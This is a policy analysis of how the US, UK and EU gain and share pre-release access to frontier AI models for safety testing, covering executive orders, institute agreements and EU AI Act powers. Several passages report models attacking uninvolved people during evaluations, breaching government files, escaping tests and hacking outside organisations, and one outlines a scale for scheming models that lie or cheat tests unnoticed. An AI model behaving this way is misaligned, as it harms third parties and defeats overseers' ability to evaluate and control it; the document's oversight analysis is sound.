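AISI ran the tests with the models' safeguards disabled, so OpenAI must have given it more access than ordinary customers get. Neither Help Net Security nor The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) gives the date AISI received GPT-6.2 Astra, so these reports do not show whether AISI had the model before release. AISI plans further tests with other companies' models.

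Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which had helped review the network's design, told British organisations to revisit their risk assessments because of the results. As with the open letter in April, the British government could test the model itself and used what it learned to warn its own companies. Other governments had to wait for the published report.

Early access to new releases may in any case become less informative. According to Inc. Russia's summary of a letter to the prime minister published on 30 November, AISI's leaders warned that companies increasingly use their strongest models internally for months before release, and may never release some of them. A government that gets access shortly before a launch would learn about these models late or not at all.

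### Who decided

The table sets out which of the disputed models each of the two European testing bodies had, and who has confirmed it.

| Model | AISI | ENISA | Confirmed by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | Tested by 15 April | Offered by 1 June, no confirmed use | British ministers; Commission spokesman |
| Fable 5 | Tested before release | No information | British minister in the Lords; Anthropic |
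| Mythos 5 | Tested before release | Testing by 10 September | British minister in the Lords; Commission spokesman |
| GPT-6 Astra | Tested before release | Had access by 10 September | AISI's director; Commission spokesman |
| Mythos 5.1 | Not at release | Not as of 10 September | AISI's director; Commission spokesperson |
| Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Reportedly held back until US review | No information | Unnamed American and British officials only |
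| Gemini 4 Argon | Testing by 12 October | No information | British AI minister |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Tested by 1 December | No information | AISI |

Developers normally decided which foreign bodies got access to their models. In April, Anthropic gave access to AISI but not the EU, and nobody has reported that Washington told it to. The American government could overrule developers, however. It did so in June with a legal order that took effect at once, and in September, according to unnamed officials, with a request. Such a request may be nearly as effective as an order, probably in part because the June order had shut off access to a company's best product, though no executive has said so.

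Governments that wanted access could only bargain for it. The Commission bargained for months even though its AI Office had a legal right of access, and none of the reports describes it using that right to get Mythos. Britain also had to lobby, despite its closer relationship and respected testing body.

It is harder to establish how much of this was the companies' choice, because AISI and the developers have not published their agreements. These might entitle AISI to every new model, in which case Anthropic may have broken its agreement over Mythos 5.1, or only to models a developer chooses to send, in which case Anthropic was free to decline. The American framework for testing new models is also secret, and in September organisations on the left and right asked the administration to release it, according to Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*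 (2026). Its terms might show whether developers have agreed to give American reviewers priority.

The public record also does not show whether AISI received or was offered anything in place of the models it could not test. Under its 2024 memorandum with AISI, CAISI could have shared test results, as far as the law and the developers' contracts allowed. The officials quoted in these months argued about access, and none mentioned CAISI sharing results.

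## The case for testing at home before sharing abroad

The main reason for the reported White House request of September was that American systems should be secure first. The senior official who spoke to Politico also said that the policy existed "because they're American companies" (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*).

Neither remark is a full argument, and no official has published one. The full case is stronger than those remarks and rests on four claims. A model that finds flaws in software endangers the networks of its home country, so that country should fix the flaws before others get the model. Each new recipient gives thieves another place to steal from. Test results can guide a rival's research even if the rival never gets the model. And if something leaks, other countries will blame the state that hosts the developer. Officials have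 used only the claim about exposed networks to explain why AISI should wait. They have complained about theft in other contexts, mostly about China. A careful defender would add the claims about test results and blame.

People who want American agencies to go first need not oppose sharing. When Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 for American organisations only, it wrote that it was working with the government to reach international partners "as quickly as possible".

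### The executive order of June 2026

Trump nearly did not sign the order on which the position rests. In late May the White House invited AI executives to the Oval Office to watch him sign an almost identical draft, but cancelled after Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, lobbied against it (Lennett, *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, 2026). Sacks reportedly dismissed the draft as "just something doomers wanted". The original draft gave the government up to 90 days with a model. Companies wanted 14, and the final figure was 30 (Geo News, *Trump signs AI order giving govt access to powerful models*, 2026).

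In the final order, the White House gave agencies 30 days to start prioritising the defence of military, intelligence and civilian government systems. The Department of Homeland Security also had to help states, rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including the most advanced models where appropriate. The clearinghouse for software flaws opened in mid-July, according to *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), a CNBC story.

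The order's testing scheme applies only to "covered frontier models", those whose hacking ability passes a threshold. Officials measure that ability with a classified benchmark, and the director of the NSA decides which models qualify. The government's 30 days with such a model end when the developer releases it to "other trusted partners", whom the government helps to choose. That release may come well before the public launch.

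The order does not mention foreign governments. AISI may or may not count as a trusted partner. If it does, it would get the model straight after the American review. The September request fits the order's sequence, but the order did not require it. In mid-October it was still an open question whether the unpublished framework rules out sharing models with other governments, according to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), an article on the legal site Lawfare.

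The administration says all this is voluntary, and in a White House fact sheet on the order, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), it denied being "in the business of picking winners and losers". Yet two people familiar with the matter told CNBC in July that the administration was dictating which companies could use the newest models. A White House official replied that the administration does not approve releases. In Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*, Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, warned that a say over trusted partners could "open the door to potential weaponization" against companies in conflict with the administration. Officials could use the same discretion against an ally during a trade dispute.

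Others think the order is too weak. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, an AI safety group, told reporters that the government needs the power to block releases that pose an unacceptable risk to national security. Strengthening American review in this way is compatible with letting allies test at the same time.

The administration also prefers national control to international rules. According to Business Standard, Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, called for a "single set of global principles and standards" at the United Nations in September, and Trump dismissed worldwide AI regulation as a "globalist scheme". At home, Trump has relied on companies' promises. On 3 December, companies that had signed a White House accord agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the year to monitor their models' safety, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with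 signers of AI accord on Thursday*.

But opposition to global regulation is no reason to exclude Britain's AISI, which does not regulate anyone and tests only with developers' consent. A government could reject every treaty and still give its testers access, as the Trump administration apparently did both before the September request and after withdrawing it.

### Securing American systems first

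The most advanced models can find unknown vulnerabilities and write working programs to exploit them with little human help, according to a House Republican Policy Committee (2026) summary of the order. Mythos Preview found thousands of unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers, Tom's Hardware reported. Someone has to confirm each flaw and write a fix, and then every hospital and bank that uses the software has to install it. A government that gets the model first can start this work while few others can find the same flaws. Allies benefit too. British hospitals, for example, use many of the same operating systems and get the same fixes.

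However, American agencies have little reason to check allies' systems, so a clearinghouse in Washington is unlikely to look for flaws in a British ministry's software. Narayan, the British AI minister, said in October that AI had helped to find and address more than a thousand vulnerabilities in two government pilots, according to The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us*. American officials could reply that Britain can check its own systems a month later, and that they can warn London about urgent flaws in the meantime. That is fair if the warnings come, but the order does not require anyone to send them abroad.

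A bigger gap in the argument is that making AISI wait protects American systems only if someone might steal the model or its output from AISI, or if a British test might go wrong. British testers do not use the model to attack American hospitals, and their work does not stop the NSA from testing it in the same week.

### Theft and accidents

American officials worry about theft. Michael Kratsios, who heads the White House science office, accused China in April of stealing American AI companies' intellectual property on an "industrial scale", according to The Straits Times' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*. In July Scott Bessent, the Treasury Secretary, said the government could sanction Chinese companies for distillation, or training a smaller model on the output of a larger one.

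A thief can distil a model using only its answers. A testing institute collects many answers, some from versions with reduced safeguards, so its archives would be worth stealing even if the weights never left the developer. The United States can vet and prosecute staff at an American laboratory, but it has to trust an ally to vet the ally's staff.

Tests can also go wrong without any theft. In July, during one of AISI's hacking evaluations, Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task, according to *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026).

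Critics can answer that American recipients pose the same risks. The Commerce Department cleared more than 100 American organisations for Mythos 5 in June, and one foreign institute adds little to that number. None of the officials who discussed the September request with reporters accused AISI of a leak. Accidents are also not limited to foreign institutes. Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, disclosed in September that an OpenAI model had got into files on a government website, reportedly during testing.

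The strongest argument for testing at home first is that delay may make the theft of a login at AISI less harmful, even though it doesn't make the login harder to steal. Someone who steals a login on the first day can look for flaws that nobody has repaired. A month later, American agencies may have gotten the worst of them fixed. The argument holds only if repairs are actually made during that month.

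### Rivals and blame

Test results could help a rival that never gets the model. If a report showed that a model took over a well-defended network on its third attempt with a particular set of tools, a rival's researchers would learn that this can be done and have a good idea of which tools to try. Their own models may not be far behind, so even a hint that saves them a few weeks would be useful. The AI Security Institute found that two recent open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well at hacking as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap was six to ten months.

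This is a better argument for withholding details than for withholding everything. An ally can learn that a model is dangerous without learning which tools brought out the danger, and developers often advertise their models' scores. But if AISI tests the model itself, it produces its own results, and American officials cannot control what the British government does with them. Someone who worries about rivals might therefore prefer to send AISI a short American summary rather than let it use the model.

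The argument about blame is mostly political. When an American model causes harm abroad, as in Australia, the victim's government will probably take it up with Washington as well as with the company. If a thief used a login stolen from AISI, other countries might ask why the United States had shared access to the model. But Washington could also be blamed for not sharing. If criminals used a new model to attack British hospitals while British testers were waiting for access, British ministers would want to know what the Americans had already found.

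### What British testers add

AISI's tests also benefit Americans, because developers can use them to improve products they sell everywhere. According to Whittaker's *Government–industry collaboration to improve frontier AI model security*, Anthropic and OpenAI reported in October 2025 that they had worked with both AISI and CAISI to strengthen their models' safeguards. In CIR Magazine's *AI safeguards ‘improving’ as systems advance*, Narayan describes AISI's work with developers as a way to "find vulnerabilities and fix them before they are widely used".

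American testers might not have found the same weaknesses alone. In the 2024 tests of Claude, the American institute used public jailbreaks, while AISI also used its own private ones. CAISI has since lost staff and has no permanent head, according to the Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026). The NSA is far larger, but the order's benchmark measures only hacking ability. It would not show whether a model's filters block questions about chemical weapons, which AISI also tests.

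Developers seem to want both testing at home and cooperation abroad. CBS News reported that Sam Altman, who called the recent American review of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra "productive", told Axios that working closely with the American, British and other safety institutes would become more important.

AISI can receive a model after American agencies do and still have time to test it before its public launch. Suppose Calder, the imaginary developer, gives its model Heron to American agencies on 1 April, to trusted partners on 1 May and to the public on 1 June. If AISI is a trusted partner, it has a month to find weaknesses before the launch. The order allows this schedule, but it also allows Calder to release Heron to partners and the public on the same day, which would leave AISI no time before the launch.

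### Building or buying elsewhere

Exclusion may also push allies to look for other suppliers. The June block, which cut off ordinary users as well as testers, led Baroness Kidron to ask in the House of Lords whether dependence on American companies had made Britain vulnerable. Baroness Lloyd replied for the government that Britain needed its own AI capabilities, according to Computer Weekly's *US suspension of Anthropic models prompts AI sovereignty calls*. Sharinee Jagtiani of the German Marshall Fund, an American think tank, suggested that European countries work more with Canada, Australia, Japan, South Korea and India to avoid relying on one partner. Narayan planned to argue for more British technology in the same October speech that announced AISI's renewed access, according to LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests*.

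In the short run this threat is fairly weak. Britain has no major AI developer and cannot create one in a few months. It could buy Chinese models. The three most used models in October on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, were Chinese, according to The Straits Times. But American companies are choosing them because they are cheap and good enough, not because Washington has shut anyone out. AISI reported that its joint tests with CAISI found one of them, Moonshot's Kimi K3, weaker at hacking than the leading closed American models. AISI also could not learn what Mythos 5.1 can do by testing a Chinese model.

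The threat is more serious over several years. If Britain or its partners built strong models of their own, the United States would have less influence over those countries, and they could make American testers wait in turn.

### How long the review takes

A month's wait harms allies much less than an open-ended one, so the length of the American review matters a great deal. The order does not set out what happens if officials want longer than 30 days. The Ethical Tech Project (2026), an American non-profit, made this one of five questions for judging the government's framework. It recommends fixed time limits, with release as the default when they run out. A similar rule for allies would give AISI the model on day 31 unless American officials had a specific reason to object.

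Open models take four to seven months to catch up at hacking. Thirty days is between a seventh and a quarter of that time, and the 90 days in the original draft would have been up to three quarters. Once open models catch up, hostile governments and criminals can download models with similar abilities, and a British warning comes too late to give anyone a head start.

The answer also depends partly on how many flaws American agencies get repaired in those 30 days. Britain's central monitoring service has cut the time it takes to fix known weaknesses in government systems from 50 days to eight, according to The Tribune. A month's head start would be very useful if repairs took eight days, but if they took 50 it would end before the typical repair was finished. Newly discovered flaws may take longer because someone must first write the fix. The order does not require the clearinghouse to publish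 its repair times.

It would also help to know whether AISI finds dangers that American reviewers miss. Both governments had access to GPT-6 Astra before its release, so they could compare their findings on the same model.

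## The case for sharing by sensitivity and trust

A government that insists on testing at home first must still decide what to share afterwards and with whom. Several researchers have proposed basing that decision on how sensitive the information is and how much the recipient is trusted. Harmless material would go to everyone, and the most dangerous material would go to a few close allies or to no one.

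Lara Thurnherr developed this position most fully in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, which she researched during a 2024 fellowship at the Centre for the Governance of AI. She asked what the British and American institutes should share with the other members of the Network, which have less access to the leading models.

### Two tests and three tiers

Thurnherr first asks whether sharing a piece of information would do any good, for example by building trust between institutes. If it would, she asks whether the information includes anything proprietary or otherwise sensitive, such as a developer's trade secrets. She also asks whether a leak could advance research into more capable models or raise national security risks, for instance by helping someone misuse a model.

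If the answer to both tests is no, the institutes should share the information by default. If either answer is yes, they should keep it out of the Network for now. If neither is yes but at least one is unclear, they decide case by case, according to their own governments' priorities.

| Tier | What Thurnherr puts in it | Who gets it |
|---|---|---|
| "No brainers" | Lessons from setting up an institute, standards for testing models and managing risks, software for running tests, definitions of an AI incident | The whole Network |
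| "Gray area" | Unfinished research, risk estimates and forecasts, detailed test methods, test results once the model is out | The Network, if the institute decides to share |
| "High trust" | Access to unreleased models, test results before release, model weights and other trade secrets, reports of cyberattacks on AI companies | Not the Network, but perhaps chosen allies |

Detailed methods are in the gray area because they would help more institutes run the tests but could also help someone misuse a model. Reports of cyberattacks on AI companies are in the top tier because a thief may learn from them how to get in. Test results change tier on launch day because, before then, a competitor or a rival state could learn from them what is coming.

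Thurnherr writes much less about sharing with chosen allies than with the Network. She suggests that institutes might share high-trust items bilaterally, but does not explain how to choose an ally or what the ally should promise in return. Her two tests therefore help an institute decide what to withhold from a large group, but it must rely on its own judgement for the harder decisions about small groups.

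### Three findings put through the tests

Suppose CAISI also gives Heron, the imaginary model, a biology test, and Heron answers 60% of the questions correctly. CAISI produced the score, but the score describes Calder's product. Calder would probably call it a trade secret before the launch and might advertise it afterwards. A leak of that one percentage would hardly help a criminal. Scores broken down by topic are riskier, because they might show that Heron beats experts at one laboratory task. Thurnherr has a similar worry about risk estimates, which could give someone a reason to break into a model.

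The result depends on how detailed the score is and when CAISI shares it. After the two institutes' joint tests in 2024, only the American one published its biology results. This may be because their tests differed, but "biology results" is too broad a category for a single rule on sharing.

The first test is easier to apply to a jailbreak transcript. The transcript shows how Calder's filters failed, so it is at least partly proprietary, which is enough to keep it out of the Network.

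The second test is harder, as the June block on Anthropic's models showed. According to the German Marshall Fund article *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity*, every model Anthropic tested could produce the exploit demonstration that led to the block. If Anthropic was right, a leak of that material would have given attackers little they could not get elsewhere. The answer to Thurnherr's question about leaks can depend on whether the leaked material is compared with nothing or with what is already available, and the question does not specify which.

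Under the framework, CAISI should not tell the Network about the flaw Heron found in the file-transfer program that hospitals use. A leak would be dangerous, so the flaw is withheld even though hospitals in most member countries may run the program.

Both tests measure only the harm from sharing. The institute considers the harm from withholding only at the start, when it asks whether sharing would do any good, and never weighs it against the risks, so a large benefit counts no more than a small one. CAISI would do better to tell the program's maker at once and warn other governments as soon as they can install a fix. If criminals are already using the flaw, it should probably warn those governments sooner, even though this would show other criminals which program to examine.

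### The benefits claimed for sharing

Thurnherr expects sharing to bring consensus, trust and capacity. The case for consensus is partly commercial. If institutes agree on how to test a model, developers do not have to meet different expectations in each country, and they have less reason to move to the country with the weakest standards. CSIS made the same argument about trade, noting that proving a product safe by ten different metrics in ten jurisdictions can be prohibitively expensive. It also pointed out that the EU's AI Office writes rules for developers that are almost all American, so the United States gains from shaping the definitions early. This argument should appeal to American officials who care little for international cooperation for its own sake.

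Capacity is the most practical of the three. Institutes have small staffs, and they can avoid duplicating work by seeing each other's unfinished research. IAPS added that sharing results would keep all the institutes informed even if only some could test the models.

But some duplication is useful. Thurnherr warns of a research "monoculture", in which every institute relies on the same methods and nobody notices the flaws in those methods. In the Network's pilot exercise, the institutes noticed the differences between their scoring programs only because each had run the same maths questions itself. Sharing also takes staff time, which a small institute may not have.

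The argument about trust seems weakest, at least under Thurnherr's own scheme. She hopes that openness will be a confidence-building measure and show that the two leading institutes take their responsibilities seriously. Yet they lose almost nothing by giving away the items they share by default. Kenya's officials would learn more about American good faith from an unflattering report on an American model than from another definition of an incident. Such a report is in the gray area at best, where each institute is free to refuse. So far, the Network's members have mostly shared items from the bottom tier.

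Others think cooperation on easy material can lead to further cooperation. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), a paper on international institutions, recommends that the institutes build secure systems for exchanging data, starting from partnerships like the one between Britain and the United States. According to the paper, companies would benefit too, and in the longer run this work would be a foundation for international safeguards like those that nuclear inspectors apply.

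### Smaller circles and finer grades

IAPS suggested that institutes share methods for testing national security risks only with partners that already exchange intelligence and can protect the material. It also proposed a secure channel for technical details and, later, a clearing house for the whole Network. The top tier of its proposed membership system would require strong cybersecurity.

Intelligence ties are an imperfect guide to who would be useful, because a country can be good at testing models without having an agreement to exchange secrets with the United States. The best-known intelligence alliance, the Five Eyes, consists of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. An inner circle based on its membership would include four of the Network's ten members and leave out Japan and Singapore, which joined Britain in leading the exercise on testing models in several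 languages.

Relations between AISI and the EU's AI Office raise the same problem. *Looking Ahead* (Thurnherr, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) sorts the two bodies' work into four levels of engagement: joint work, coordinated work, exchange of information, and separate work. It recommends joint tests of models after release, shared tools and even mutual recognition of results, but it would keep sensitive pre-release tests separate to limit the risk of leaks. At the time, AISI had evaluated 16 models and the AI Office none, so the AI Office had more to gain from a joint project.

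This arrangement would let the AI Office learn how to test, but it would not help much with a dangerous new model. The officials who enforce the EU's rules would see AISI's findings at the same time as the public, or not at all.

*Pre-Deployment Information Sharing* (2024), a paper on early warnings, proposes a more precise scheme that breaks each dangerous ability into the simpler skills a model needs first. Its example is scheming, in which a model secretly pursues goals its developers did not intend. The scale starts with a model that can reason about itself and about people who might restrict it. Further along, the model can lie about its abilities in a test, and at the end it can cheat the test without anyone noticing.

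Under this scheme, security rises with each step toward a dangerous ability, up to formal classification if necessary. An institute that learns of a new step warns the others, provided they can protect the information. This is better than one label for all results because institutes can share less sensitive findings widely and limit the most sensitive ones to a few people. Partners also get a warning before the dangerous ability is complete.

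However, somebody has to draw up a scale for each danger, and the paper offers its list for scheming only as an illustration. Current models can probably all do the first few steps, so a warning about those steps would give a partner no new information. The useful warnings come later on the scale, where institutes are less willing to share them.

The same paper borrows two devices from American intelligence agencies. One is a marking that lists the countries allowed to receive a document. In the paper's hypothetical version for AI institutes, cleared staff with a need to know could see the material wherever they worked. The other is the tearline, a line in a secret report. The text below it gives the substance without the sources or methods.

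Tearlines would solve part of the problem with Heron's jailbreak transcript. CAISI would put the transcript and the wording of the attack above the line. Below it, CAISI would report that a certain class of attack beats Calder's filters, how often it works and whether Calder has fixed it. Singapore's institute could then look for the same weakness in other models. But it could not check CAISI's conclusion and would have to trust that the short version left out nothing important.

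### Members outside the inner circle

When a developer releases a model worldwide, the countries in the outer circle are exposed to it like everyone else, and a bank in Nairobi faces the same attackers as a bank in New York. Under Thurnherr's scheme, Kenya's officials would learn the test results after the launch at the earliest. They could not judge whether the institutes were right to withhold something, because they would not know what it was.

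*The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026), a comment from the London think tank Chatham House, made a related complaint about the American restrictions in June. It said that shutting out foreign safety institutes and allies "weakens the evidence base" that countries would need in a shared crisis, such as a financial crash that AI had caused or worsened. It also warned that G7 summit talk of a scheme for "trusted partners" would raise fears of a growing gap between countries with access and those without.

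A second complaint is about who decides. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, accepts that there are reasonable arguments for tiers, such as vetting experts before they use a model without safeguards. But it asks who sets the tiers, on what published criteria, and what a country can do if it is placed in a lower one. Outsiders cannot check the classified threshold in Trump's June order, whereas the EU's AI Office gets its access powers from a published law.

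The same objection applies to Thurnherr's scheme, because the sending institute applies the tests. An official who wanted to protect an American company from embarrassment could answer "unclear" and then decide against sharing without giving a reason. A modest remedy would be for the institute to tell members which kinds of results it is withholding and on which of the two grounds. Members could then challenge a decision without seeing the withheld results.

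Defenders of tiers can reply that outer members might be worse off without them. If governments had to share each result with all ten members or with none, cautious ones would often choose none, and developers might be less willing to let governments test their models at all. A small circle produces findings that someone can later summarise for the others. This is a good argument for having an inner circle, but it does not justify secrecy about how a country gets in.

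Countries left outside may also choose models they can examine without anyone's permission. RUSI notes that Singapore's national AI programme builds on Qwen, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba whose weights anyone can download. A government that expects to stay in the outer circle may accept a less capable model so that it can run its own tests.

### When the inner channel closes

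Thurnherr's scheme for the Network treated Britain and the United States as the two members with privileged information. In 2026 their positions differed, because the US government could affect whether Britain saw American companies' models. A framework for deciding what CAISI and AISI should share with the other members is less useful when AISI is itself waiting for access.

AISI did not have access to Mythos 5.1 in September, and the reported White House request came later that month. Access was only partly closed, since AISI kept working with the companies, but the closure affected the kind of access that Thurnherr reserved for the most trusted allies.

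Friendly relations in one area also did not guarantee them in another. In late June the EU and several European governments joined Pax Silica, an American-led effort to secure supplies for the AI industry, while the White House was restricting their access to leading models. Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) concluded that allies would have to get used to being trusted partners only in some cases. A "trusted" tier is therefore less stable than its label suggests, because politicians can move an ally out of it for reasons unrelated to how well the ally keeps secrets.

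Those who favour bilateral sharing can point out that the channel soon reopened. *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) summarises newspaper reports that the restored access covered unreleased models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. A country without a close relationship might not have been listened to. But the reports also suggest that lobbying by one British minister brought access back, and if so, the next minister may be less persuasive.

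Trust among specialists held up better than political permission to share access. More than 100 senior American and allied cyber experts called on Washington to lift the June restrictions within a week, and GMF judged that relations between European and American cyber specialists remained strong. GMF proposes a transatlantic working group where governments could settle disputes over access before they lead to bans. It also argues that the United States needs its allies because Germany, Japan, the Netherlands and South Korea control important parts of the AI chip supply chain. That gives those countries bargaining power, but GMF does not list Britain among them.

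A written agreement could also reduce the harm when access is closed off by specifying in advance what would be shared instead. If Washington delayed AISI's access to a model, CAISI would send a tearline summary of its own tests, then the full results after the launch. AISI could not run its own attacks, but British officials could still learn that a model was dangerous before the public report. The American government might accept this more easily than joint testing, since it would control what the summary contained.

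## The case for pooled access and a legal right to test

An ally that receives a summary written by CAISI and approved by Washington still depends on an American decision about what to mention. Some politicians and researchers therefore want partner governments to see what the best-placed testers see. Governments could pool access, by testing a model together or opening their records to one another, or they could pass laws that make developers grant access. Few people have argued for both. British ministers want cooperation but have not made testing compulsory. The EU has compulsory powers but so far no pool that includes countries outside the bloc.

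### Why a partner should see the model

The argument starts from the fact that the risks cross borders, sometimes before a model's release. An OpenAI model, for example, reportedly got into Australian government files during testing. Business Standard reported that when the White House request became public in September, the British government replied that such risks "do not stop at national borders and no country can tackle them alone".

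Most governments also cannot get access on their own. AISI is the best-funded government testing body, and even it did not get access to some models in 2026. Smaller institutes have less expertise to offer developers in return for access. Pooling could also suit developers, who might prefer one joint test to ten separate ones.

The third claim is that neither a company nor a single government should choose who is warned. Suppose CAISI finds the flaw in the hospitals' file-transfer program while testing Heron, the imaginary model. Calder, its developer, would rather avoid bad publicity before a launch, and American agencies have their own hospitals to protect first. Neither has a duty to hospitals in Nairobi. If testers from four governments had read the same transcript, any of those governments could warn the Nairobi hospitals even if another stayed silent.

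This last claim matters most to the argument. The first two show that other countries need warnings, which CAISI could send without giving anyone else access to the model. Pooled access is necessary only if the partners have reason to doubt that the warnings will come or be complete, as they do after the events of June and September.

### Who supports it

The broadest statement is "A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models", which Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched on 21 September 2026. According to Asianet Newsable's *UN Chief Welcomes Call for Control of Frontier AI Models by Finland*, they asked for mandatory testing before release, enough access for independent evaluators, shared reporting of serious incidents, and "trusted evaluation" for countries in all regions. They also want UN members to consider a new international institution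 that could set standards and verify compliance.

The signatories included Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, and the leaders of Australia, Canada, Kenya and Singapore, so at least half of the Network's members were represented. The United States, China, Britain and France were not on the list, according to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models*. The list therefore omits the countries with the leading developers, as well as Britain, which has the best foreign access to them. The call is not binding and sets no threshold at which testing would become compulsory.

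British ministers prefer agreements between governments. On 13 October Britain and Canada renewed their partnership on AI security, promising to share information on the risks and abilities of advanced models and to explore staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations (Cabinet Office, *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership*, 2026). The full announcement, published in The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Great Britain*, adds that the two governments will use "appropriate Five Eyes channels for sensitive reporting". This is one of the few published arrangements between AI institutes' governments that specify a route for sensitive material, but neither country promises to help the other get access to a model.

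Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian computer scientist who chairs the International AI Safety Report, proposed in 2023 that several countries fund a network of non-profit laboratories to study dangerous AI and defend against it. He wanted shared research more than shared test results, but he shared the worry that one company or government would hold the knowledge alone. Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the AI Act, is the Parliament's most prominent supporter of compulsory testing.

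### What the Commission can demand

The EU's AI Act gives the Commission two main ways to get information about general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. The Commission has been able to enforce these powers since 2 August 2026.

Under Article 91 of the EU AI Act, the Commission can request the documents the Act requires a provider to keep, or any further information it needs to check that the provider is obeying the law. The AI Office may first hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider, and a scientific panel of independent experts can ask the Commission to send a request (SpringLex, *Article 91 Power to request documentation and information*, 2024).

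Article 92 lets the AI Office request access to a model and evaluate its compliance if the information obtained under Article 91 was insufficient. The office may also evaluate models "with systemic risk", roughly the most powerful ones, to investigate EU-wide risks without first finding that information insufficient. According to the European Commission's *Article 92*, the office must consult the AI Board, which is made up of member state representatives. Its request must give reasons, a deadline and the possible fines for refusing. Under Article 101, these fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

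*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*, which the European Commission adopted in July 2026, sets out how far that access can go. The Commission can ask for access to the source code, the model weights, the computers that run the model, the means to inspect and change the model's state while it is running, and everything the developer's own employees can see. It can also make the developer switch off logging so that the company cannot see which questions the testers ask. No published agreement gives AISI or CAISI rights this broad.

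The Commission may appoint outside experts to do the testing. They must keep what they learn confidential, have proper security, and be independent of the developer. To judge their independence, the Commission looks at their contracts with any AI provider over at least the previous twelve months. That could count against a foreign institute such as AISI, which tests models under agreements with the same companies.

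### How it has used these powers so far

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives the date as 24 August, and Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. In one set, the Office asked unnamed developers about security, independent outside testing, and how they monitor models after release. It sent the other set to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data.

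The requests about security followed incidents in which models escaped from their tests, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), a German trade news story. The Commission also said it was building secure environments to test the most advanced models itself, and was in close contact with Anthropic and OpenAI about this. By mid-October it was investigating both companies over agents that had hacked outside organisations, according to Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026).

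All the requests described so far were for information. The Commission has not announced an evaluation under Article 92, so nobody outside it knows how a developer would respond to a demand for weights. Even the duty to supply information has not always worked. Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, reported that the Commission had admitted OpenAI failed to file the report the Act required about an incident in May.

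### Does a right to test include a right to share?

Article 78 of the EU AI Act requires everyone who applies the Act to protect trade secrets, source code, security interests and classified information. Officials may request only the data they strictly need and must delete it when they no longer need it. Recital 167, an explanatory passage in the Act, gives the aim as "trustful and constructive cooperation" between EU and national authorities. In that sense the EU already pools access, because the AI Office tests on behalf of 27 countries.

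Article 78(5) allows the Commission and the member states to exchange confidential information with regulators in countries outside the EU where this is necessary and consistent with international and trade agreements. They must first have a bilateral or multilateral confidentiality arrangement with those countries that guarantees adequate protection.

The paragraph does not require the developer's consent, which is its biggest legal difference from the exchanges between AISI and CAISI, which depend on what their contracts with developers allow. A developer could still go to court to stop a transfer of its trade secrets, but it would have to show that the transfer was unnecessary or the protection inadequate, whereas under a voluntary agreement it may only have to refuse.

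The paragraph is also limited to information, so the Commission could share a finding about Heron but probably could not lend a partner its login, which it would have obtained for its own evaluation. The partner must be a "regulatory authority", but neither AISI nor CAISI regulates anyone. The Commission might read the term broadly, or the exchange might have to go through a British or American regulator.

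No such arrangement for AI appears to exist. The closest is an administrative arrangement the EU signed with Singapore in November 2024. *Singapore and the European Union Agree to Strengthen Collaboration on AI Safety* (Singapore's Ministry of Digital Development and Information, 2024) lists exchanges of information and joint tests of general-purpose models but does not mention confidential information. In December 2025 the EU and Canada agreed to deepen contacts between the AI Office and Canada's institute, "with the possibility of laying out more detailed cooperation in the future" (Government of Canada, *Joint Statement of the first meeting of the Canada-European Union Digital Partnership*, 2025). Neither text is a confidentiality arrangement, though either could lead to one.

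Supporters of exchange can argue that telling a foreign regulator is very different from telling the public. A 2025 article on Oxford Law Blogs made the same distinction about disclosure to the EU's own regulators, and criticised the Act for failing to draw it. Publication helps rivals copy a product, whereas officials who receive a secret have a legal duty to keep it. Developers may answer that the strength of this duty depends on the foreign country's law.

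In an emergency, the Commission may not need an arrangement. Under Article 78(4), the duty of confidentiality does not affect authorities' existing rights and obligations to exchange information and issue warnings, including in cross-border cooperation. The Commission could probably warn Kenya about a flaw that Heron had found if it left out Calder's secrets.

### Models that are not on the EU market

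A right to test is much less useful if it begins only when the developer starts selling the model. Article 2 of the Act excludes research, testing and development work on a model before it goes on the market. According to The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans*, Benifei and three other members of the European Parliament concluded that the rules do "not apply to the research, testing or development phase", leaving Europeans "unprotected".

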